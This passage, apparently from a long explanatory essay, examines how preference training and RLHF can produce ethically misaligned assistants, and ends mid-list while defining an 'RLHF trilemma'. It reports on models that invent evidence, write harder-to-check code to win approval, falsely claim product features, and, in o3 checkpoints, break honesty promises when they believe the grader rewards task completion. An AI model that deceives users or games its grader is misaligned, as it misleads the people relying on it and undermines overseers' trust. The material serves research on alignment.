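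## When satisfying raters departs from ethics

Even if a developer perfectly applies a fair rule for settling disagreements among raters, the resulting assistant can still behave badly, because people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Behaviour is ethically misaligned if it earns a good score but fails an independent moral standard.

### What the definition covers

Ethical misalignment is easy to confuse with other faults:

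- Bias need not involve a moral standard. A reward model that favours bullet points is biased, but it wrongs nobody.
- A plain error usually fails the training signal too. If a model gives the wrong year for the moon landing because it never learned the right one, the right year would have scored better.
- A critic may simply have different morals. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong will object to a recipe for beef stew, but most users and developers don't share that standard.

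The critic may be right about meat, since wide acceptance doesn't make a standard correct. But researchers can't settle ethics before they test a model. A charge of misalignment is most convincing when it uses a standard that people with opposing moral views share, such as not deceiving someone who relies on your advice.

Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will persuade a tenant to leave early, and one draft invents a law requiring the tenant to go within a week. Annotators judge the drafts by how well they serve the landlord, and all of them choose this one. The draft is still misaligned under the definition, because it deceives the tenant, who took no part in the comparison. Agreeable models already do something similar when they endorse deceit and forgery that users describe.

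Suppose a user wants help lying to his sister that their late mother's savings have run out, when half the money is hers. The assistant refuses to write the lie and says that she should get her share. Most raters dislike this answer, but it meets the standard, so it is not misaligned. The assistant would become misaligned if training taught it to write the lie instead. Raters might have disliked a preachy tone rather than the honesty, in which case their objection would be fair.

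### The argument and its premises

The argument that preference training causes ethical misalignment has three premises:

1. The reward tracks what raters approve of when they read an answer.
2. This approval can differ from what raters would want on reflection, from other people's interests, and from what is right.
3. Where they differ, optimisation follows the approval.

There is good evidence that rewards track approval. Reward models predict roughly 70% of annotators' choices. In a pilot study reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people usually checked a computer program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in a benchmark. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts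 and another's. Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

One objection is that rewards also differ from what raters approve of. Reward models can favour jargon that people dislike, and a developer can't blame raters for that. Developers now also use other signals, such as programs that check answers, so the premise that AI is trained on human preferences applies only to the part of training that relies on raters' comparisons.

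Following people's approval can cause serious harm in particular cases even if it mostly helps. One objection to the third premise is that people usually approve of good behaviour, but that does not rule out such harm. Suppose annotators prefer the honest answer 80–20 on 90% of prompts and a dishonest one 60–40 on the rest, and the base model gives both answers equal probability. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.2, the tilt strength β is its inverse, 5. The closed-form solution raises the odds of each preference to the fifth power, and overall honesty rises from 50% to 91%. On the prompts where annotators prefer dishonesty, it falls from 50% to 12%. An average ethics score would show a large improvement and hide this fall.

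### Convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when raters can't easily check an answer. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another of the same size to write programs. They trained both first on examples and then with PPO. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

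They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without saying whether an output came from before or after PPO. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
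| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

If correctness is constant, each additional correct output that judges approve removes an error, and each additional wrong one adds an error. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first row, errors rose much more than approval did, which implies that judges accepted about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones out of every 100. Their final error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

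The trained question-answering model invented or cherry-picked evidence and made arguments with subtle causal mistakes. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common errors that people look for. This behaviour earned approval while misleading the people who relied on the models, so it fits the definition, even though no developer intended it and the models need not have intended it either.

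The time limit may have contributed to the judges' errors, since they had three minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, too long to read in full. But they earned twice as much for a correct verdict on a question as for a wrong one, so they had a reason to try. The verdicts behind the first reward model also came from people with no time limit, so giving raters more time may not prevent the problem. The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF because its training reward came from automated tests, not human comparisons.

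The problem may also be hard to catch afterwards. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

### Feedback after the consequences

People can also approve of advice that they later regret. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. The researchers scored each outcome by its true utility:

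- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

A customer who pays $500 when a suitable television costs $400 gets a score of 0.8. If no television has 8K resolution, an honest answer leads to a score of 0, while a false claim that leads to a purchase gives −1.

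As the assistant trained on ordinary immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues instead simulate the purchase and its result before asking for feedback. A rater who gives feedback immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence this prediction by exaggerating. In the simulation, a separate process generates the result without using the assistant's claims. Even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate, the assistant can't improve the result by lying about the product.

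The researchers then had 200 people use assistants trained in one of the two ways:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Feedback after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants at first, so a developer who measured only immediate satisfaction would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

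A language model supplied the training feedback, so the study shows that people can be satisfied with misleading advice, but not that their own comparisons would have trained the assistant to give it. Real shoppers can also read reviews or look up a product's specifications.

Showing raters the consequences of a response doesn't help when the harm falls on someone else. If the landlord learned that the false letter had worked, he would probably rate it even higher. To correct for this, the feedback would have to include the consequences for the tenant.

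### Mixed results on five ethical tests

The most direct test of the whole claim comes from Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They trained four open models, three from the Pythia family and Llama 7B, on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers. From that point, the researchers trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. These were the average results:

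| Test | Change from start to finish | Step with the most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising 983 wrong actions | Missed 56.8% at first, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO | Both steps helped |
| Agreeing with 1,152 stereotypes | Rose from under 40% to over 80% | Imitation |
| Choosing true answers on TruthfulQA | Accuracy fell by 25% in relative terms | Imitation |
| Revealing private details | Rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |
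| Writing toxic text | No clear change | None |

Li and colleagues conclude that general preference data doesn't reliably make a model trustworthy. However, their test may overstate the improvement in recognising wrong actions. The models had to answer yes or no to whether an action was wrong, and every action in the test was wrong, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly. On the stereotype test, that model would have agreed with every stereotype. After training, the models answered yes more often on both tests, so a general tendency to answer yes could explain part of both the improvement in recognising wrong actions and the increased agreement with stereotypes. Adding harmless actions to the test would show whether the models had become better at telling right from wrong.

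Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy caused the rise in stereotyping, which fits this explanation. The privacy test also has a weakness, because the person asking for a phone number had supplied it earlier in the same conversation. The model therefore revealed nothing new to them, although it did ignore an instruction to keep the number private.

Training the model to imitate the answers annotators preferred caused most of the damage to truthfulness and most of the stereotyping. This step taught the model nothing about the rejected answers. An answer can be preferred simply because the alternative is worse, and about 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers slightly increased toxicity, and later training that contrasted them with the rejected ones reduced it again.

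The largest of these models had about 7 billion parameters, and the dataset wasn't designed to prevent stereotyping or protect privacy. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, arguing that size alone doesn't make models more trustworthy. They may be right, but commercial developers also add safety data, which this experiment left out. The results are therefore good evidence of how generic comparisons affect small models, but weak evidence about current assistants.

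In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) found something similar for racial bias in a newer model, Llama 3 8B. They tried three forms of preference training and measured open and hidden bias against African Americans. In most cases, training made the bias worse or left it about the same.

### Moral advice that changes with the wording

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 with people on moral dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the first experiment used 22 problems and 285 Americans. On problems that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. On the others, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for inaction even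 when acting would help more people.

The effect is clearest in questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

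The models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Asking about the same dilemma in two ways can separate this tendency from omission bias. Suppose a neutral adviser would recommend acting half the time, and another adviser leans 20 points towards inaction and 15 points towards "no". If the question is "Should I act?", both leans discourage action, and the second adviser recommends it 15% of the time. If the question is "Should I do nothing?", the leans pull in opposite directions, and it recommends acting 45% of the time. The average is 30%, and the omission bias is the 20-point gap between that and the neutral 50%. The lean towards "no" is half the difference between the two results, or 15 points.

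In dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the difference between "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

Omission bias isn't clearly a moral fault. Many people believe causing harm is worse than allowing it, and an adviser who knows little about someone's life may have good reason to be cautious. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which biases to remove from a model is itself an ethical choice, since these mental shortcuts often work well. Giving someone opposite advice because they phrased the question differently is much harder to defend, since no common moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the question calls for a yes or a no.

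The evidence that fine-tuning caused these biases comes from comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Maier told Dolan that attempts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused the biases, and that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such problems. According to the published paper, the intuitions of ordinary people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

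This comparison points to chatbot training as a whole, which includes demonstrations and safety data as well as preferences. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, says only that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications". Nobody has shown that raters preferred "no" answers. The study therefore shows that the models failed to be consistent, but not that this failure satisfied the training signal, which the definition also requires.

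Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a better test of the cause. They swapped instruction datasets between models, repeated the training with different random seeds, and measured more than 30 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. So fine-tuning can bring out a bias whose form depends largely on pretraining.

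Tests like these are also sensitive to small details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. Li and colleagues' models moved towards "yes", while Cheung and colleagues' chatbots leaned towards "no". If a test doesn't balance its wording, researchers may therefore mistake either tendency for a moral view.

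### What counts as a labelling error

When an annotator prefers the landlord's false letter, it may seem obvious that the label is wrong. Whether it is an error depends on what the annotator was supposed to do. Coyne describes the roles of extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence and exercising authority. Each has its own test for a mistaken label:

| Annotator's role | A label is wrong if | What disagreement means |
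|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | The designers would have chosen differently | Usually noise |
| Giving evidence about facts | It conflicts with the facts | Someone is mistaken |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | It misrepresents those views | The community may be divided |
| Exercising authority | It falls outside what the annotator had the right to decide | People want different things |

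If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the landlord example, the label is wrong if the designers forbid deceptive letters, and correct if they would have approved this one. Because the designers decide which labels are correct, annotators in this role can't reveal a fault in the designers' own morals.

When annotators supply evidence about facts, designers should take an unexpected label seriously, because it might show that the designers are mistaken. Expertise matters more than representativeness here, and a majority vote can reduce error if each person is right more often than not. But Wen and colleagues' judges fell below that threshold, from 57.1% accuracy before the model was trained to 41.5% afterward. Suppose every judge has the same chance of being right on each question, and their errors are independent.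 A majority of five would then be right about 63% of the time before training but only 34% afterward, and hiring more judges after training would make the labels worse.

Annotators with authority settle a question for everyone else, somewhat as a legislature does, and don't need to discover a correct answer. A developer can't discard their decision just because it disagrees. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. A group hired to please landlords, for example, does not have this authority over tenants.

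Coyne also argues that a single process shouldn't combine incompatible roles. For example, choosing annotators because they agree with the designers removes the independence that would give them authority. He recommends separating the questions that annotators answer. Designers could decide on tone, experts could judge a dose of medicine, and a sample of the community could judge whether a phrase is offensive.

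Political controversies are harder. Coyne would let a representative group decide whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. That would make the decision more democratic, but the group could choose to withhold a plain fact. Someone who regards honesty as a moral requirement could still call the resulting behaviour misaligned, even if the group had legitimate authority to decide.

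### Preferences as a guide to values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even if developers measure them perfectly. It rejects the "preferentist" approach, in which developers treat preferences as an adequate account of human values and try to make AI systems satisfy those preferences.

One objection to training on preferences is that they leave out the content of values. A person may choose an answer because it is kind, fair or flattering, and the ranking is the same whichever reason they had. A model trained only on rankings can't learn which reason should apply in a new situation.

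Another objection is that some values may not fit on a single scale. Someone may be unable to say whether a frank letter to a grieving friend is better or worse than a gentle one. If the two were equal, slightly improving the frank letter would make it the better one. But the person may still be unable to choose, which suggests that the letters weren't equal. A reward model has to score one letter as better than, worse than or equal to the other, so it can't represent a case where none of these is true.

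Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the usual theory of rational choice doesn't say which preferences are morally acceptable. A person who always prefers the crueller option can satisfy all its rules. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. People already judge professionals this way. A good accountant helps clients pay less tax but won't forge their receipts, even if that would please them. Under a similar standard, an assistant could take the landlord's side in a dispute without lying to the tenant.

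A defender of preferences can accept many of these criticisms and still ask who will set and apply the standards. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who often face cases that existing rules don't settle. Judges must then rely on values, which raises the question of whose. A rule against deceiving tenants doesn't say whether a letter may exaggerate how noisy the coming building work will be. If developers decide such cases privately, outsiders can do little to challenge the decisions. Coyne warns that relying on the designers' judgement risks elitism and paternalism.

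Comparisons can make these decisions easier to scrutinise, because outsiders can ask who made the comparisons, repeat them with other people, and check whether a minority was consistently outvoted. Even a mistaken preference can be useful evidence that a developer's theory of good behaviour is wrong.

This defence describes what preference training could offer more than what it usually offers. Developers seldom publish much about their annotators or instructions, so the public can't hold them to account in this way. Raters also need the relevant facts, because they can't take a lie into account if they haven't noticed it.

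People who negotiate a standard also express preferences about it, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to ask people. Preference training usually has people choose the answer they like better, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask them which rules an assistant should follow. For the landlord's letter, that would mean telling both landlords and tenants that the law is invented, then asking whether an assistant should write such letters at all.

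## Whether faster learning makes alignment less reliable

Most of the evidence that preference training is fast comes from different experiments than the evidence that it does harm. If the speed and the harm have the same cause, developers can only make a model more reliable by training it more slowly or stopping sooner. The case for such a trade-off goes like this:

1. A policy learns quickly only if the reward model gives clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.
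2. Those differences can be wrong, and a large wrong gap pushes the policy as hard as a large correct one.
3. The longer training continues, the more it exploits the reward model's errors.

Each of these statements is true of some training runs. But together they imply a trade-off only if reward models with larger gaps also tend to make worse errors, and often they don't.

### Why small score gaps slow learning

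Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish two properties of a reward model. Reward accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true standard. Reward variance is how widely its scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so two reward models can be equally accurate but differ in variance because their scores are spaced differently.

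Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Consider an idealised policy with one adjustable number for each possible answer, where a higher number makes that answer more likely. Without a KL penalty, each step changes the number for answer y in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose the policy writes answers A and B equally often, and the reward model scores them 0.6 and 0.4. The step for A is its probability, 0.5, times the 0.1 by which its score exceeds the average, which gives 0.05. If the scores are 0.501 and 0.499, the step is only 0.0005. The reward model ranks the answers the same way in both cases, but the policy takes a hundred times as long to learn the preference when the scores are closer.

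Razin and colleagues prove a more general limit for language models. The time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a thousandfold fall in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. When variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy and stays flat for some distance, so training can't quickly reach steeper ground. Actual training can take longer than the minimum. In the example with A and B, variance falls 10,000-fold, which raises the minimum about 22-fold, but training time rises 100-fold.

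Multiplying every score by ten would widen the gaps but wouldn't solve the problem, because in the closed-form solution it has the same effect as multiplying the tilt strength β by ten, which also increases the effect of every error. It also amplifies noise, because developers estimate each step from a limited sample of answers. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends that Razin and colleagues found. They put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

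With best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are.

Small gaps can also be correct. A 90–10 preference gives a gap about five times as wide as a 60–40 preference, so a policy that is equally likely to write either answer learns the 90–10 preference about five times as fast. That seems right, since a narrow majority is a weaker reason to change the model. A developer could speed up learning by keeping only the majority's choice on each pair, but this would be a real trade-off, because the extra speed would come from making a 60–40 split look unanimous.

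### Accurate reward models can be slow

A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still make learning arbitrarily slow. This happens when it gives almost identical scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, and its scores differ widely only for answers the policy almost never writes.

A policy can also learn quickly from an inaccurate reward model. Suppose there are 100 possible answers to a prompt, and a reward model gives the best one a very high score and puts the other 99 in reverse order, with scores near zero. Of the 4,950 pairs of answers, it correctly ranks only the 99 that include the best answer, so its accuracy is 2%. The policy still soon learns to give the best answer. Razin and colleagues prove that the time this takes is at most proportional to 1 divided by the answer's initial probability, so it helps if the base model already gives that answer fairly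 often.

The full theorem goes beyond these extreme cases and shows that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning. A developer could therefore have an accurate reward model that also leads to fast learning, although the theorem doesn't show how to build one.

The best reward model also depends on the language model it trains. If a reward model gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else, it works well for a language model that sometimes writes that answer. If the language model almost never writes it, nearly all the scores are the same and learning stalls.

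The results about fast learning assume an idealised policy with a separate number for each answer and exact calculation of every training step. Neither assumption holds for language models, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments.

### Seven rewards for one language model

Their main experiment started with Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters that had already been trained on demonstrations. Because human judgements would have been expensive, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true standard. They used it to relabel comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and trained five new reward models on those labels.

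Of the five reward models, one learned only from pairs of answers written by the Pythia policy itself, one only from UltraFeedback pairs, and the other three from mixtures of the two. For comparison, the researchers trained the policy directly on ArmoRM's scores, and on a version of those scores with the same ranking but smaller gaps.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
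|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate scores with smaller gaps between them raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. The true reward's variance was less than half that of the learned model that trained the policy fastest, so the policy had less to learn from at the start.

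Training on a learned reward model lost its lead when it continued for long enough. The true reward levelled off sooner than it did with direct training, and in some cases it fell. Developers usually make only a few passes through their prompts, so they may stop while a fast but imperfect reward model still produces a higher true reward.

After one pass, Razin and colleagues calculated how well each property of a reward model predicted progress, using correlations that run from −1 to 1:

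| Property | Correlation with the rise in the reward used for training | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues tested only a handful of reward models and built one to be perfectly accurate but slow to learn from, which pulls the correlations down. They say the relationship can differ with other reward models. The combined measure predicted true reward best, which makes sense if variance determines how fast the policy moves and accuracy determines whether it moves in a useful direction.

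The five learned reward models are evidence against a necessary trade-off between faster learning and reliable alignment. Raising the share of the policy's own answers in the training comparisons from 0% to 100% doubled variance, made training faster, and raised accuracy on those answers, which the reward model had to judge, by about seven percentage points. Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers fell by 13 points, but most of that loss came in the last step, from 75% to 100%. The 75% mixture was almost as fast as the 100% version and much more accurate on UltraFeedback.

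A second experiment used four public reward models to train several language models, and the results looked more like a trade-off. On RewardBench, a common test of accuracy, the four scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4. The least accurate had the highest variance for every starting language model. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, so anyone who watched only the training score would have chosen it. But the most effective reward model varied by language model and wasn't always the most accurate.

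ArmoRM is itself a reward model, with whatever biases it acquired in training. These experiments measure how reliably a policy improves by ArmoRM's standard, which may not match what people want or what is right.

### Training past the peak

Over-optimisation means training past the point where a rising reward-model score still means better responses. The best-known study of it is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against them, and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the standard as each policy moved away from its starting point.

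They measured the distance moved as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is convenient because, for small values of β, KL divergence grows with β² while average reward grows with β. Early progress therefore looks like a straight line when plotted against d. For reinforcement learning, the change in true reward closely followed

d × (a − b ln d)

where a describes how quickly the true reward rises at first and b how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. Both have to be estimated from experiments. For illustration, let a = 1 and b = 0.3:

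| Distance d | KL divergence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.09 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 784 | About 0 |

The gain peaks where the slope, a − b − b ln d, is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1), or about 10.3. It falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), or about 28, which is e (about 2.7) times the peak distance whatever the values of a and b. Beyond that distance, the formula predicts a model worse than the one training started with.

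Best-of-N followed a different curve, d × (a − bd), with its own values of a and b. The true reward climbed higher before it fell when the reward model was larger or was trained on more comparisons.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same pattern in summaries. They optimised policies to different degrees against an early reward model and asked people to judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, although the reward model predicted that they would keep improving. This evidence is more direct because the standard is human judgement instead of a reward model.

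Errors in the scores don't always make the answers worse as optimisation continues. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Optimisation then raises the average quality and the average error by equal amounts. Half of the increase in the average score comes from error, but the answers still get better at every value of β.

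A decline requires errors to dominate the very highest scores. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a strange piece of text that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10, and all other answers score 0. Under the closed-form solution, the strange text makes up about 1.5% of the policy's answers at β = 0.5 and 69% at β = 1. A small test set drawn before training would probably not include this text, so the reward model could look accurate and still fail badly.

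This also explains why accuracy matters more the longer training lasts. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward with a smaller KL divergence, so they didn't have to move as far into unfamiliar text.

### Ways to stay fast without over-optimising

In the illustrative curve, stopping at half the distance to the peak still brings about 84% of the gain, with a quarter of the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It raised the reward model's score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the true reward.

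To stop training at the right time, a developer needs a measurement that doesn't come from the reward model. The developer could have judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers from the current and starting policies, which would estimate a win rate to within about three percentage points. This is little work next to a training set of tens of thousands of comparisons. But it works only if the judges can recognise better answers, and the judges in Wen and colleagues' study often couldn't.

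Some biases, such as a preference for agreeing with users, act from the start of training. Stopping early limits how far they grow but doesn't prevent them.

Collecting new comparisons during training deals with the reward model's errors more directly. When a policy starts writing a new kind of answer, people can judge some examples and the reward model can learn from their judgments. Both the 2017 experiments on robots and games and Google DeepMind's label-saving method collected comparisons throughout training, which suggests that doing so can speed up training and also protect it against outdated scores.

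Developers can also train several reward models and trust a high score only if all of them give it. If two reward models each overrate 10% of bad answers, and their errors are independent, both will overrate only 1% of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste and colleagues found that this kind of cautious scoring almost eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-N. With PPO, it reduced the problem, and combining it with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance.

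Combining reward models can also speed up learning. Razin and colleagues suggest that it makes a flat objective less likely, because one reward model may separate answers that another scores almost equally. But it takes more computation, since several models have to score each answer, and it can't remove errors that all the models share.

Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. In a 2024 follow-up to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work, Rafailov and colleagues found that policies trained with DPO and similar methods got worse as they moved further from the starting model, sometimes before the first pass through the preference data was complete.

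### Learning what the grader wants

A model can exploit a reward model's errors without representing the reward model at all. For example, if jargon earns high scores, training makes jargon more common. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. A grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of automated tests.

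Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model aiming for a high score and a model aiming to help will act alike whenever helping earns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collaborated on the work.

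Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, it is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

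The documents had to state both sides' preferences because, in early tests that described only one party's preference, models inferred that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given text saying that European law favoured a certain style, and it inferred that the leadership must support European law.

For each style, the researchers calculated

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

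where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, they trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

The main experiment used checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and European law. The trend was much stronger in some evaluations than in others.

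In another test, a model could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set described the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
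| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking the promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Its honesty therefore seems to have depended largely on what it thought would earn a high score.

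Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Changing the model's beliefs shifted its behaviour towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points in the unmodified model, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

### Human raters and automated graders

These results are more about graders in general than about human preferences. The documents described an automated grader of computer code, and the o3 run rewarded capabilities such as passing tests. The late checkpoint could break its promise without any annotator preferring dishonesty. A developer who replaced all human comparisons with automated checks could still end up with a reward-seeking model.

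Similar behaviour could develop in preference training, because guessing what a rater likes works on almost any prompt. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversations, but they did not test this and restrict their claims to the settings they measured. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training a finished product would have had, so the 87% figure doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

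In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect using the same method on OLMo 3, but it did not appear. OLMo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. It differs from o3 in many ways, including its training data and developer, so this result doesn't refute the findings about o3. But it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers isn't enough by itself to produce measurable reward-seeking.

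One possible explanation is the variety of the training tasks. A trick that works on only one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, but reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, can be reinforced on every kind of task. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show that even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start of training, it can dominate by the end if the tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be.

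*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on different models and reinforcement-learning setups. Like the o3 study, the framework applies to reinforcement learning in general, not specifically to human feedback.

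None of this work compares a fast method with a slow one that reaches the same level of performance. The o3 results link reward-seeking to the amount of reinforcement learning, so a method that needed fewer steps might produce less of it. But it might instead teach the model about its grader sooner. Testing this would mean training the same starting model with both methods, stopping each run at the same score on an outside test, and measuring how strongly the model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour.

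### The proposed RLHF trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the much broader claim that preference training faces a mathematical limit. They argue for a "trilemma" in which no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, be feasible to run, and stay robust when conditions change, all at the same time. If they are right, developers who want fast training have to give up either representation or robustness. They believe current systems mostly sacrifice representation.

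The paper defines the three properties as follows:

- A policy is representative if the reward model's estimate of its value is within ε of its average value to the whole population.
- Training is tractable if the number of samples and computing steps grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube, of the size of the problem.
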